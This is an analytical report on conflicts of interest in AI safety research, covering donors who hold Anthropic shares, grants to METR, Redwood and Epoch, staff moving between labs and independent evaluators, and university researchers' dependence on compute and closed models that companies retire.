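Whether Bass's claim about the portfolio is accurate depends on when the assets were valued. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. Large foundations usually file many months after their financial year ends, so this total probably leaves out most of the recent rise in Anthropic's value. If it does, and Good Ventures does hold the shares, adding $7.7 billion brings the total to $17.8 billion, of which Anthropic is about 43%. At the November price, the same calculation gives 54%. If the $10.1 billion already included the stake at its full value, Anthropic would be 76% of the assets. The claim was therefore probably an exaggeration in September and may have become true since.

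Bass's case is weakest on the link between Good Ventures and METR. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organization TED. RAND (2024), a research institute, announced about $38 million for a joint project with METR, and METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's part at about $17 million. RAND's partial list of the group's donors included the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. METR's current list of supporters also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

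METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The essay describes METR's later, wider range of donors as a deliberate move away from Coefficient.

But the donor list doesn't show whether Bass is right about METR, because it gives no amounts and ends with "many others". In its August 2026 funding update, METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, more than four times its Audacious grant. Protos reported the figure but didn't name the donors. Bass is wrong about METR if most of the money came from people with no stake in Anthropic, but his argument has some force if a fund that holds Anthropic shares supplied a large part of it. Even then, METR wouldn't be on the company's payroll. Outsiders can check where Epoch AI's larger donations come from, because it lists them with their amounts.

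The one documented path from an Anthropic investor to METR is through Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR's list of funding includes money recommended by that fund. It also includes Longview's pooled funds and the Astralis Foundation, both of which Transformer expects to benefit from giving by Anthropic employees. METR bars donations from lab employees, but money in a pooled fund can be hard to trace to an individual donor.

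Bass's argument fits other groups better. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025, and in October 2026 it gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million, nearly half of all the Coefficient money Epoch has listed. If Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares pay for these grants, both groups have an indirect interest in the company's success. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, after the attack on Hugging Face, and that interest could have been a reason to judge OpenAI harshly. METR led the investigation, and nothing suggests that the findings were unfair to OpenAI, but Bass's reasoning would apply to that work too.

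#### Has METR gone easy on Anthropic?

In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR can't risk offending the company. METR published another critical assessment in early November, weeks before the stock market debut. After analyzing about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

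The November finding is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it seems. It embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but shareholders might welcome the news that the company was moving twice as fast. A donor who cared only about the share price therefore had little reason to want it suppressed. The May review is better evidence because it criticized the company's reasoning and contained no good news for investors. Neither document can show whether METR left out something worse.

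#### Coefficient's reply

Berger had rejected the general charge before Bass's post appeared, telling Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He also argued that Redwood's work clearly would not exist without philanthropy, that governments had struggled to keep staff at their safety institutes, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. After the post, he wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Moskovitz wrote that they were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit".

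These replies answer the suggestion that Moskovitz is enriching himself or that Coefficient owns the stock, but not Bass's main point, because a foundation with more valuable shares can give away more money even if nobody profits personally. Tuna chairs the organization that recommends the grants, so it matters little to a grantee which of the couple's entities holds the shares. A fuller answer would include how much of the money for AI safety comes from Anthropic shares and when the foundation plans to sell them.

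Coefficient began funding AI safety work in 2015, six years before Tallinn led that first investment in Anthropic, so the stock in Bass's feedback loop can't explain why Coefficient took up the subject. The stock could still explain part of how much Coefficient spends on it now. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 and says that donors don't control its reporting.

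### If the share price halves

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $4 billion in shares of one company, Lab A, and gives away 5% of its assets each year, or $500 million. If Lab A's share price falls by half, the foundation loses $2 billion, and at the same payout rate its annual giving falls by 20%, to $400 million.

Two safety groups each spend $6 million a year. One gets all of it from this foundation, and the other gets $600,000 from each of ten funders, including the foundation. How much each group loses depends on how the foundation makes its cuts. The second group's loss also depends on what the other nine funders own.

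| What happens after the fall | Group with one funder loses | Group with ten funders loses |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation cuts every grant by 20% | $1.2 million (20%) | $120,000 (2%) |
| The foundation has promised $350 million to health charities and takes the whole cut from its other grants | $4 million (67%) | $400,000 (7%) |
| All ten funders keep 40% of their assets in Lab A, and each cuts every grant by 20% | $1.2 million (20%) | $1.2 million (20%) |

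If each post costs $275,000, the average used for Millrace, the single-funder group would lose four or five people in the mild case and about fourteen in the severe one. In the severe case, the $350 million promise would leave $50 million for other grants, down from $150 million before the fall, a cut of two-thirds.

Having ten funders protects a group only if they don't all own the same shares. When every funder cuts in proportion to its losses, the fraction of the budget that a group loses is

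loss = d × (s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ)

where *d* is the fall in the lab's price, *s* is the share of the group's budget that each funder supplies, and *w* is the share of that funder's assets in the lab. A group could lower its exposure by finding one large donor with no AI shares, and it could leave its exposure unchanged by collecting thirty donors who all work in AI.

The cut would usually come slowly, because funders often promise multi-year grants and a foundation can spend more of its capital in a bad year. In this example, the foundation could keep giving $500 million by raising its payout to 6.25%. Good Ventures might well do this, since Tuna and Moskovitz intend to spend their fortune rather than preserve it.

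The example also bears on Bass's claim that a grantee can't afford to harm the lab. Suppose a harsh report permanently lowers Lab A's share price by 2%. The foundation loses $80 million, or 0.8% of its assets. If it cuts all its grants by the same percentage, the group with one funder loses $48,000 a year and the group with ten loses $4,800. Neither would have much financial reason to soften the report, but the foundation has far more at stake. So lab shares are most likely to influence research through the donor's choices, unless a report could seriously damage the company.

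TNW wrote that independent scrutiny of AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares crashed, money for safety research would shrink just when failing companies might be cutting corners. The field already lost a major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Some organizations also had to return money they had received. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that donations from Anthropic's staff would not have to be returned, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

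Funding can swing even without a crash in share prices. Redwood reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Part of this swing may be accounting, since American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. Redwood kept working by drawing on its reserves, which fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. Coefficient then gave it $36.6 million, enough for more than twelve years at the 2024 rate of spending. A group in Redwood's position has to think hard about one funder's next decision whether or not that funder owns AI shares.

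### Pressure, selection and caution

A donor with lab shares could affect research by pressing a group to change its findings or by funding groups that already agree with it. Groups might also shape their research to avoid upsetting the donor. Each of these leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

#### Donor pressure

In this case, the donor asks for something and the group fears losing its grant if it refuses. A message or a witness could prove that this happened, but neither Bass nor the other critics of Anthropic-linked money presented such evidence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient who is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that this had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but reported that no mechanism existed to prevent it from doing so.

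Nobody in this dispute has described a grantee losing its funding after resisting pressure. That is mildly reassuring, because such a grantee would have good reason to complain. Grantees that gave in, however, would have little reason to say so.

#### Choosing like-minded groups

A donor that funds only groups it agrees with can influence a field without asking its grantees for anything. Even if every grantee is honest, the field can lean one way because people with other views found no funding. Reading the grantees' work will not reveal this, because it does not show what unfunded researchers would have produced.

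Holly Elmore has come closest to making a specific accusation. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and has said publicly that Coefficient doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her group has a direct interest in the matter, and a funder could turn it down for other reasons, such as doubts about whether protests work. Her claim would be easier to assess if Coefficient published the applications it declined, with reasons, though many applicants would object.

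Transformer expects little of Anthropic's money to go to groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that building superhuman AI would be disastrous. It expects more to go to groups that run tests, study alignment or write workable policies. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Someone can sincerely believe this is the most effective way to reduce risk, but it also costs Anthropic's shareholders the least.

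These choices matter more because funding is concentrated. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organization, said in May 2026 that the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million. It also recruits founders to start organizations in areas where it sees gaps, so it helps decide which safety groups exist. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that only a few dozen people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety, many of them junior.

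Berger expects the new donors to be less uniform. He predicted that well under half of the new money would follow the advice of organizations like his, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will decide for itself. This would help if the new donors disagreed about AI. But Transformer points out that many groups that monitor Anthropic already share a worldview with its employees, and donations from those employees would strengthen that worldview.

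#### Trimming in advance

Groups can also adjust their work to what they think a donor wants, without the donor saying anything. They might drop a project before proposing it, or leave the harshest sentence out of a summary. As with Millrace's drift away from tests for deception, an outsider could hardly tell this from an honest change of mind without comparing similar groups. Research on corporate sponsors in other industries has made such comparisons.

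The incentive to avoid offending donors can begin before any money arrives. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. Many of those employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a nonprofit that hopes for their support might be careful not to offend them for months beforehand. During that time it would have no grant to disclose, so a list of its funders would not show the problem.

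In a fundraising post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the labs' free model access as an example. METR was then open to some donations from lab employees, but has since ruled them out. It has told Transformer that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Turning down money shows more resolve than writing a policy, but outsiders don't know how large those donations were.

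### Donors who pay for criticism

Defenders of lab-equity philanthropy can point to donors who fund criticism of companies they have invested in. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates twelve AI companies on 65 safety criteria. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosed the funding. Coefficient has also published a post asking other donors to enter the field and "correct our blind spots".

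These cases show that such donors don't demand praise, but they are weaker evidence on whether lab shares affect which criticism gets funded. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, even as it lowered Anthropic's score, and the company may gain more from beating its rivals than it loses from a low score. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has contributed to the rating method. The low scores are evidence of independence, but SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy explaining how it handles these ties.

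A better test is whether donors who hold lab shares fund groups whose success would greatly reduce the value of those shares. Pause advocates are the obvious example, and they appear to get little of this money. But donors who cared only about their shares would not fund safety groups. They would fund opponents of AI regulation, such as the Abundance Institute, which Transformer also expects to receive little from Anthropic-linked donors. The pattern fits donors who fund the kind of safety work they believe in, which happens to be compatible with their company's survival.

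Bass would answer that regulation helps Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors. That could be true of a licensing scheme only a few large companies could afford, but it is much less plausible for a rule that would let outside evaluators stop Anthropic from releasing its own model. The specific rules a donor's grantees propose are therefore more informative than whether they favor regulation in general.

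Moskovitz and Tuna could remove much of the financial conflict by having their nonprofit sell its Anthropic stake and buy a broad mix of assets. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the nonprofit could sell once any restrictions on early investors expire. Its grantees' budgets would then no longer move with one lab's share price. But if the donors had sold in early 2025, when the stake was worth about $500 million, they would have given up billions of dollars that can now go to safety research and malaria prevention. Selling also wouldn't change their views about AI, and therefore which groups they choose to fund.

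## What follows from staff moving between independent groups and labs?

A researcher who used to work at a lab, or hopes to, ties a safety group to that lab more directly than a donor who owns shares in the lab, and this tie doesn't appear in any list of funders. People move in both directions between labs and outside groups, and many also work at grantmakers in between.

### Where people come from and where they go

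People who leave labs sometimes start independent groups. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, before she founded METR. Others start rival labs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

Training programs supply many of the newcomers. MATS, a nonprofit, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, including staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows to date. It said about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups, including Apollo Research. MATS says its autumn program lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel.

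The 80% figure doesn't show how many of these alumni work for labs. In an earlier call, MATS said that more than 200 were at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood and METR. In a 2024 MATS survey, 49% of respondents had jobs in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently and 1.4% worked on making models more capable. A rough count of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, relied on AI tools and one person's judgment. It found about 30 people, or 4.5%, at frontier labs, not counting those on safety teams, who matter most for independence.

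MATS does not treat a lab job as a failure. It reported that mentors judged 41% of 56 scholars in its winter 2023–24 program (about 23 people) able to get an offer from a lab's safety team, and 16% (about nine) able to found a new safety organization. Labs also run their own fellowships, such as Anthropic's, in which company staff mentor outsiders doing safety research. The company can watch a researcher work for months before deciding whether to make an offer.

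The labs do not publish figures on where their departing safety staff go, so the best evidence on senior people comes from individual careers.

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, then the Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic | January 2025 |
| Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Forethought, a research nonprofit | Early 2025 |
| Lukas Finnveden | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | Summer 2025 |
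| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | November 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | METR | By 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | METR | After June 2026 |
| Thomas Kwa | METR | OpenAI | After August 2026 |

Five of the seven came from one grantmaker, and two of those five went to Anthropic. The table covers only publicly documented moves, so it can't show what share of all staff go to labs.

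Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was also an unpaid adviser to METR, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. He no longer has a role there and now works for a company that METR assesses. He has defended working at a lab by arguing that a careful company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy. He also argued that if Anthropic dropped out of the race, its rivals would welcome the news, partly because they could recruit more easily.

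Cotra led the technical AI safety program at the grantmaker Coefficient in 2024 and contributed to its AI giving strategy in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* shows that she sat on Redwood's board while leading Coefficient's work on technical AI research, the field in which Redwood seeks money. This overlap does not show that she influenced any grant to Redwood. Open Philanthropy had a conflict-of-interest policy and acknowledged that many of its staff had close personal ties to organizations that benefited from its grants. It said these ties gave staff useful information but also created conflicts.

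Greenblatt moved between two independent groups, Redwood and METR. In June 2026 he still called himself Redwood's chief scientist in his discussion forum profile, *ryan_greenblatt*. That summer he worked under contract to METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

Some people have moved from a lab to independent groups and then back to a lab. Daniel Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI and two at Redwood before he led METR's research on AI agents, according to METR's *Daniel Ziegler*. He has since left METR, and Barnes has named him among the safety researchers now at Anthropic.

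### The pay gap

METR has to recruit from the same pool as the labs. It assesses the labs' arguments about the safety of their models, and those arguments depend on details of training that few people understand. In a fundraising post, METR said that this work meant "hiring and paying for staff that might otherwise work at frontier AI labs". It called growing its team the main constraint on its research, and said that fundraising limited its recruiting because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

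Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers and engineers had received pay packages as high as $10 million, about the size of the AI Safety Fund when it started. That was the top of the market, and most safety researchers surely earn much less. If the package covered four years, it would come to $2.5 million a year, about nine times the $275,000 average used for Millrace. METR's $71 million in new commitments would pay for about 258 person-years at Millrace's rate, but only about 28 at the lab's. Independent groups can't outbid labs for the most sought-after people, so they depend on researchers who will accept less.

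Even people who care little about money have a reason to consider the higher offer, because they could give it away. An Anthropic employee described the company's donation match in late 2025. Relatively early employees could pledge up to half their shares and have Anthropic add three dollars for every one. Later employees could pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. Suppose each has shares worth $4 million:

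- The early employee pledges $2 million and the company adds $6 million, so charities get $8 million. That pays for 29 years of a $275,000 post.
- The later employee pledges $1 million and the company adds $1 million. The $2 million pays for about seven years.

On these terms, someone who left a nonprofit for an early job at Anthropic could have donated enough to pay for a replacement many times over. The donation makes up for the departure only if the nonprofit can find a replacement, and the money comes late because many employees must wait to give their shares away. If the share price falls before then, the gift will be worth less.

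Kwa worked on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete before he left for OpenAI. When he left, he wrote that the average research engineer seeking the most impact should choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic, because one person at METR can direct more resources. He made an exception for himself because he thought OpenAI was the better place to study whether AI systems were about to start improving themselves, and he said money was not the largest factor.

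### Joe Carlsmith's case for going to a lab

Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written for years about the danger of AI systems seeking power, announced his move in November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He said he would help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave, known as its constitution or model spec.

Carlsmith argued that a model could cause a catastrophe while obeying a badly written spec. He gave some weight to the objection that specs matter little because the worst outcomes would come from a model that ignores its instructions, but he expected a spec's content to affect how well training makes a model obey it. He also thought he was especially well placed to do this work.

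He argued more broadly that a lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying alarming behavior in the most advanced models and setting standards that other companies copy. He thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it. But he said he didn't need to be right about this, because he knew people doing good work at institutions he considered more harmful. He cared more about whether his own work at Anthropic would help.

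Carlsmith answered some of the objections and largely conceded others:

- **Outsiders are better placed to restrain the labs.** He agreed that slowing AI development was extremely important, but wanted safety research to advance too. He added that a lab can promote restraint from inside by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.
- **Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people.** He called this a real concern, and said that he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on making it worse.
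- **Employees can't speak freely.** He negotiated terms before joining. Anthropic must approve his writing about his work there, but he can write about anything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps its communications staff informed of his plans.
- **Working there will change his views.** He had published many of his main views already and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, but he did not promise to keep those views.
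- **His move will make Anthropic look safer than it is.** He answered this by publishing his disagreements. He put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the company from outside. The reader had a point, because Carlsmith compared Anthropic with a world in which it doesn't exist and said he would not detail what he might do elsewhere. He admitted in a footnote that picturing such a world requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

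A harder problem is that his reasoning works only for one person at a time. Each critic who joins may do more good inside than outside, but if enough of them join, few senior people will remain outside to judge the company. He acknowledges this effect in his concession about concentration but doesn't estimate how large it is.

Carlsmith made part of his decision testable by saying that he would treat losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave. He has spoken in public since, including in Forethought's podcast episode *Consciousness and Competition*, but consciousness is a fairly easy subject for an Anthropic employee to discuss. Published criticism of Anthropic's decisions would be a better sign that the terms work.

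### Should safety staff take shares?

A commenter on the post asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity. Someone who evaluates Claude's character might have to say that further training is unsafe, and would lose a lot of money if the company acted on that warning.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and was worse for the company's leaders, who have more shares and more influence. But he said the amount was too large to turn down casually. He wanted some for donations and some for his own security, freedom and family. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep the question open, and give them up if his role or his understanding changed.

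An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of his shares to charity defended taking equity. He said he couldn't recall the value of his shares ever affecting what he argued for inside the company. Another commenter answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee had stronger arguments. He said his colleagues would give far larger sums to causes he cared about, so refusing his shares would barely reduce his wish for Anthropic to succeed. He also thought his friends, his job and his social circle biased him far more than his shares did.

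His first argument weakens the case for one employee refusing shares, but it also implies that the bias extends to anyone outside the company who hopes its staff will fund their cause. His second argument may be right, but that is no reason to leave the financial bias in place, because a company can change how it pays people much more easily than it can change who their friends are.

The commenters also disagreed about which choice makes a warning more credible. A colleague who says "this will cost me money too" may persuade other shareholders inside the company. Outsiders often assume that talk of danger is good for business, so they probably find a safety researcher with no shares more convincing.

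Carlsmith distinguished several policies. A company could pay everyone in cash, pay only its safety staff in cash at the same total value, pay safety staff less, or rely on social pressure to make them refuse shares. Paying less would drive away researchers who care about both safety and money, and social pressure would mostly reduce the pay of the most conscientious people. Equal pay in cash avoids both problems, though an employee could still fear losing a high salary. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the company could also require safety staff to sell theirs on a fixed schedule once they are allowed to sell.

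### Shared knowledge and trust

An investigator who has worked in a lab knows roughly which records exist, who keeps them and what a normal week of training looks like, which helps an outside group with limited time on site. Former colleagues may also be more willing to propose a joint project, or to share a worry that they would not send to a stranger. One researcher who went from Redwood to Anthropic wrote after a year that he intended to collaborate more closely with his former colleagues at Redwood. He attributed his low output that year largely to a lack of good project ideas, so moving to a lab had not been enough to make his research succeed.

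The same familiarity can narrow the questions people think to ask. Two researchers who trained under the same mentors may both overlook a possibility that an aviation safety inspector would raise. Familiarity can also favor insiders. If personal contacts help people get access to models, a group led by former lab employees starts with an advantage. METR hired researchers "out of top PhD programs" in 2026, according to its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). This may widen its range of views somewhat, although the programs that train AI researchers have their own ties to the labs.

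### The hope of a lab job

An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the lab has never mentioned a job. After Kwa announced his move, one commenter argued that METR's independence as an evaluator was now doubtful, because if working there is a good way to get hired by a lab, its staff have an incentive to write reports that labs like.

Kwa's own case offers little support for this. In the same post he wrote that OpenAI lacked the thoughtfulness needed to build superhuman AI responsibly, and that it should probably have placed its GPT-5.6 model in a higher risk category. He wrote this the day before he started the job, so it shows little about what he would have said while hoping for an offer. But OpenAI hired him from an organization that had just published a report that was awkward for the company, so criticism by an employer evidently doesn't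 rule out a candidate.

Credit rating offers better evidence, because analysts often join companies whose debt they have graded. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left a rating agency for a firm they had rated. It compared the agency's ratings of that firm with another agency's, both before and during the run-up to the move. Suppose two agencies give a firm the same grade, and one raises it by a step while its analyst is about to join the firm. If the other agency leaves its grade unchanged, the estimated inflation is one step. If both agencies raise it, the firm has probably become safer.

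The departing analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers before they moved. The study found no such inflation for the other firms they rated, which suggests that they were not simply generous raters. It could not establish what the analysts intended. Some may have come to think well of a firm and then wanted to work there, in which case the prospect of a job did not cause the rating.

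The prospect of a job can also improve the work. Kempf (2020) found in *The Job Rating Game* that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate rating analysts. If a lab hires evaluators for their skill, an ambitious evaluator has a reason to be thorough. Both results can hold, since someone could do excellent work in general and still go easy on one company.

The first study would be hard to repeat on AI evaluators because it needs two organizations that judge the same thing on the same scale, and outside evaluators rarely do that. METR and Redwood worked as one team when they tested OpenAI's monitoring, and in November 2026 OpenAI gave its four embedded groups different questions. Having two groups assess the same model separately would cost more, but it would give outsiders a way to detect this kind of bias. A cooling-off period, which delays evaluators from joining a company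 they have judged, addresses the incentive for bias but doesn't help detect it.

### Shares kept after leaving

People who leave a lab often keep shares in it, which gives them a much more direct interest in its share price than a grant from a shareholding foundation does. Suppose a former employee of Lab A earns $275,000 at a nonprofit and still owns $2 million of Lab A's shares. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 2%, as in the earlier example of the foundation, the researcher loses $40,000, or about 15% of a year's pay. The group with a single shareholding funder there lost under 1% of its budget.

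Staff who hold shares in a former employer also have a conflict of interest when they evaluate its rivals, because a rival's troubles might raise the value of those shares. An evaluator that only keeps staff away from their former employers would miss this.

Shares can also make people freer to speak, because a researcher with savings doesn't need to please the next employer. One former OpenAI employee wrote that getting rich there had helped him break with the field's usual assumptions, but that this doesn't work reliably.

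A company has the most power over former staff when it can attach conditions to what they own. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI then released former staff from these agreements. Carlsmith criticized Anthropic for its past use of secret non-disparagement agreements, and noted that it had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones.

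### Losing senior people

A small group can survive losing a grant more easily than losing the only person who knows how to run its hardest tests.

Barnes claimed that METR had not drawn many experienced people away from other safety work, because only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time technical safety jobs. A critic replied with a list of METR employees who had been part of the AI safety community for years. Barnes conceded that her first wording was an overstatement and said she had meant technical researchers. The critic thought that organizers and communicators were at least as scarce, and that by that measure METR had taken more from the field than she allowed.

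Barnes named 30 safety researchers at Anthropic from memory, and expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. By her account, 21 had come from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine from universities or nonprofits. If her list is typical, Anthropic has taken more safety researchers from its competitors than from independent groups. Independent groups still lose out, because they might have hired the researchers who moved between labs. The best-known case is Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to do much the same job. Fortune suggested that a company's commitment to safety might become a bigger factor in recruiting. Researchers willing to leave therefore have some power over the labs, but they use little of it to help independent groups if they only move to other labs.

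A group can also lose bargaining power when someone leaves. After Kwa's move, a commenter argued that labs had cooperated with METR partly because it produced a widely recognized measure of AI progress, and that OpenAI could now make its own with the help of one of the people behind it. The concern is reasonable but probably overstated. People take METR's chart seriously because an outside group applies the same test to every company's models, and OpenAI can't acquire that by hiring a researcher. METR does lose Kwa's skill, and anyone who could replace him will probably have a lab offer too.

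## How dependent are university researchers?

A tenured professor can publish a finding that embarrasses a lab and still have a job the next day. The university pays the salary and can dismiss the professor only for serious cause. Few people at a nonprofit have that protection. But a professor needs the same closed models as everyone else, and often has far less computing power than a lab. The test of need, control and substitutes therefore gives a different answer for each resource:

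| Resource | Need | Who controls it | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's salary | High | The university, within the limits of tenure | Posts at other universities |
| Pay for students and postdocs | High | Public agencies, foundations, companies, the university | Another grant, or paid teaching |
| Computing power | Depends on the experiment | The university, public programs, cloud companies | Shared machines, smaller models |
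| A particular closed model | High for questions about that model | The lab | None |

Tenure protects only the professor. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who run most of the experiments, are on short contracts, and many of them will soon apply to the labs for jobs. A professor can also change subject easily, which lowers dependence in Emerson's sense. If Lab A shut Millrace out, the nonprofit would lose its main purpose, whereas a professor who was shut out could spend the next few years on open-weight models.

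Public grants spread the risk further, since no lab has a say in them, but they have become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave out about as much money as before in the 2025 financial year but made about 20% fewer new grants. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Professors who keep missing out have more reason to accept company money. University groups that specialize in AI safety also apply to the same few foundations as the nonprofits, so they have less protection than a computer science department as a whole.

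### Four GPUs

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In image recognition, the average company model in 2021 was 29 times the size of the average university model. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

Companies still build far more notable AI models than universities do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which Epoch selects by hand for advances in performance, historical importance or heavy citation. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies alone produced 87, universities alone produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. The previous year's list had no purely academic model. The counts show that nearly all the systems most in need of study belong to companies, but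 they don't measure research quality, and a professor doesn't need to build a notable model to study one.

The best figures on computing power come from a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, which Allen and Taufer still cited in November 2026. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

A common data-center GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four hold 320. At the usual precision, each parameter of a model takes two bytes:

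- An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one GPU.
- A model with 675 billion parameters, the size of the largest open one that Mistral offered in 2026, needs 1,350 gigabytes, or 17 GPUs. Even after compression to half a byte per parameter it needs about 338 gigabytes, slightly too much for four.

This is only the memory for storing the model. Computing gradients or training it further takes much more.

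Four GPUs are still enough for a lot of good work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers used a median of four, while the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. The median probably also reflects that researchers choose questions their machines can handle. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying papers from leading language-technology conferences. In safety research, small models can often show how a kind of misbehavior arises in training, but not whether it persists in very large models.

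### When the model disappears

A researcher who uses a closed model can't keep a copy of it. The company can retire the model or replace it under the same name, and its successor may give different answers to the same prompts.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat software engineering studies from two leading 2024 conferences. One had tested whether adding facts about a program to the prompt helps a model summarize the code. Most of its experiments used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which was no longer available, so nobody could repeat that part. The original authors had also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo without recording which version. Angermeir and colleagues ran a later version 30 times, at a total cost of about $30, and compared the scores, where higher is better:

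| Programming language | Original score | Range that held 95% of the new results |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 16.96 | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Python | 16.38 | 14.51 to 15.49 |
| PHP | 19.99 | 16.62 to 17.01 |

The conclusion changed along with the scores. The extra facts still helped slightly in Java, but in Python and PHP the model now did worse with them than with the study's simpler comparison prompts. The original result may have been true of only one version of one model. We can't be sure because the version number is missing and the instructions are incomplete, but money was clearly not the obstacle.

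Of the 18 studies that looked complete enough to repeat, Angermeir and colleagues could run only five and fully reproduce none. Missing files and careless documentation stopped more studies than retired models did. Researchers can fix those problems themselves, but only the company can bring back a retired model.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, checked whether the models used in 5,242 medical papers were still available. In 42% of the cases where a paper used a particular model, the company had already retired it by publication or was due to do so within two years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its retirement for December 2026. That gives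 each model a life of about 16 months, so a five-year doctorate could outlast three such models in a row.

#### Current retirement policies

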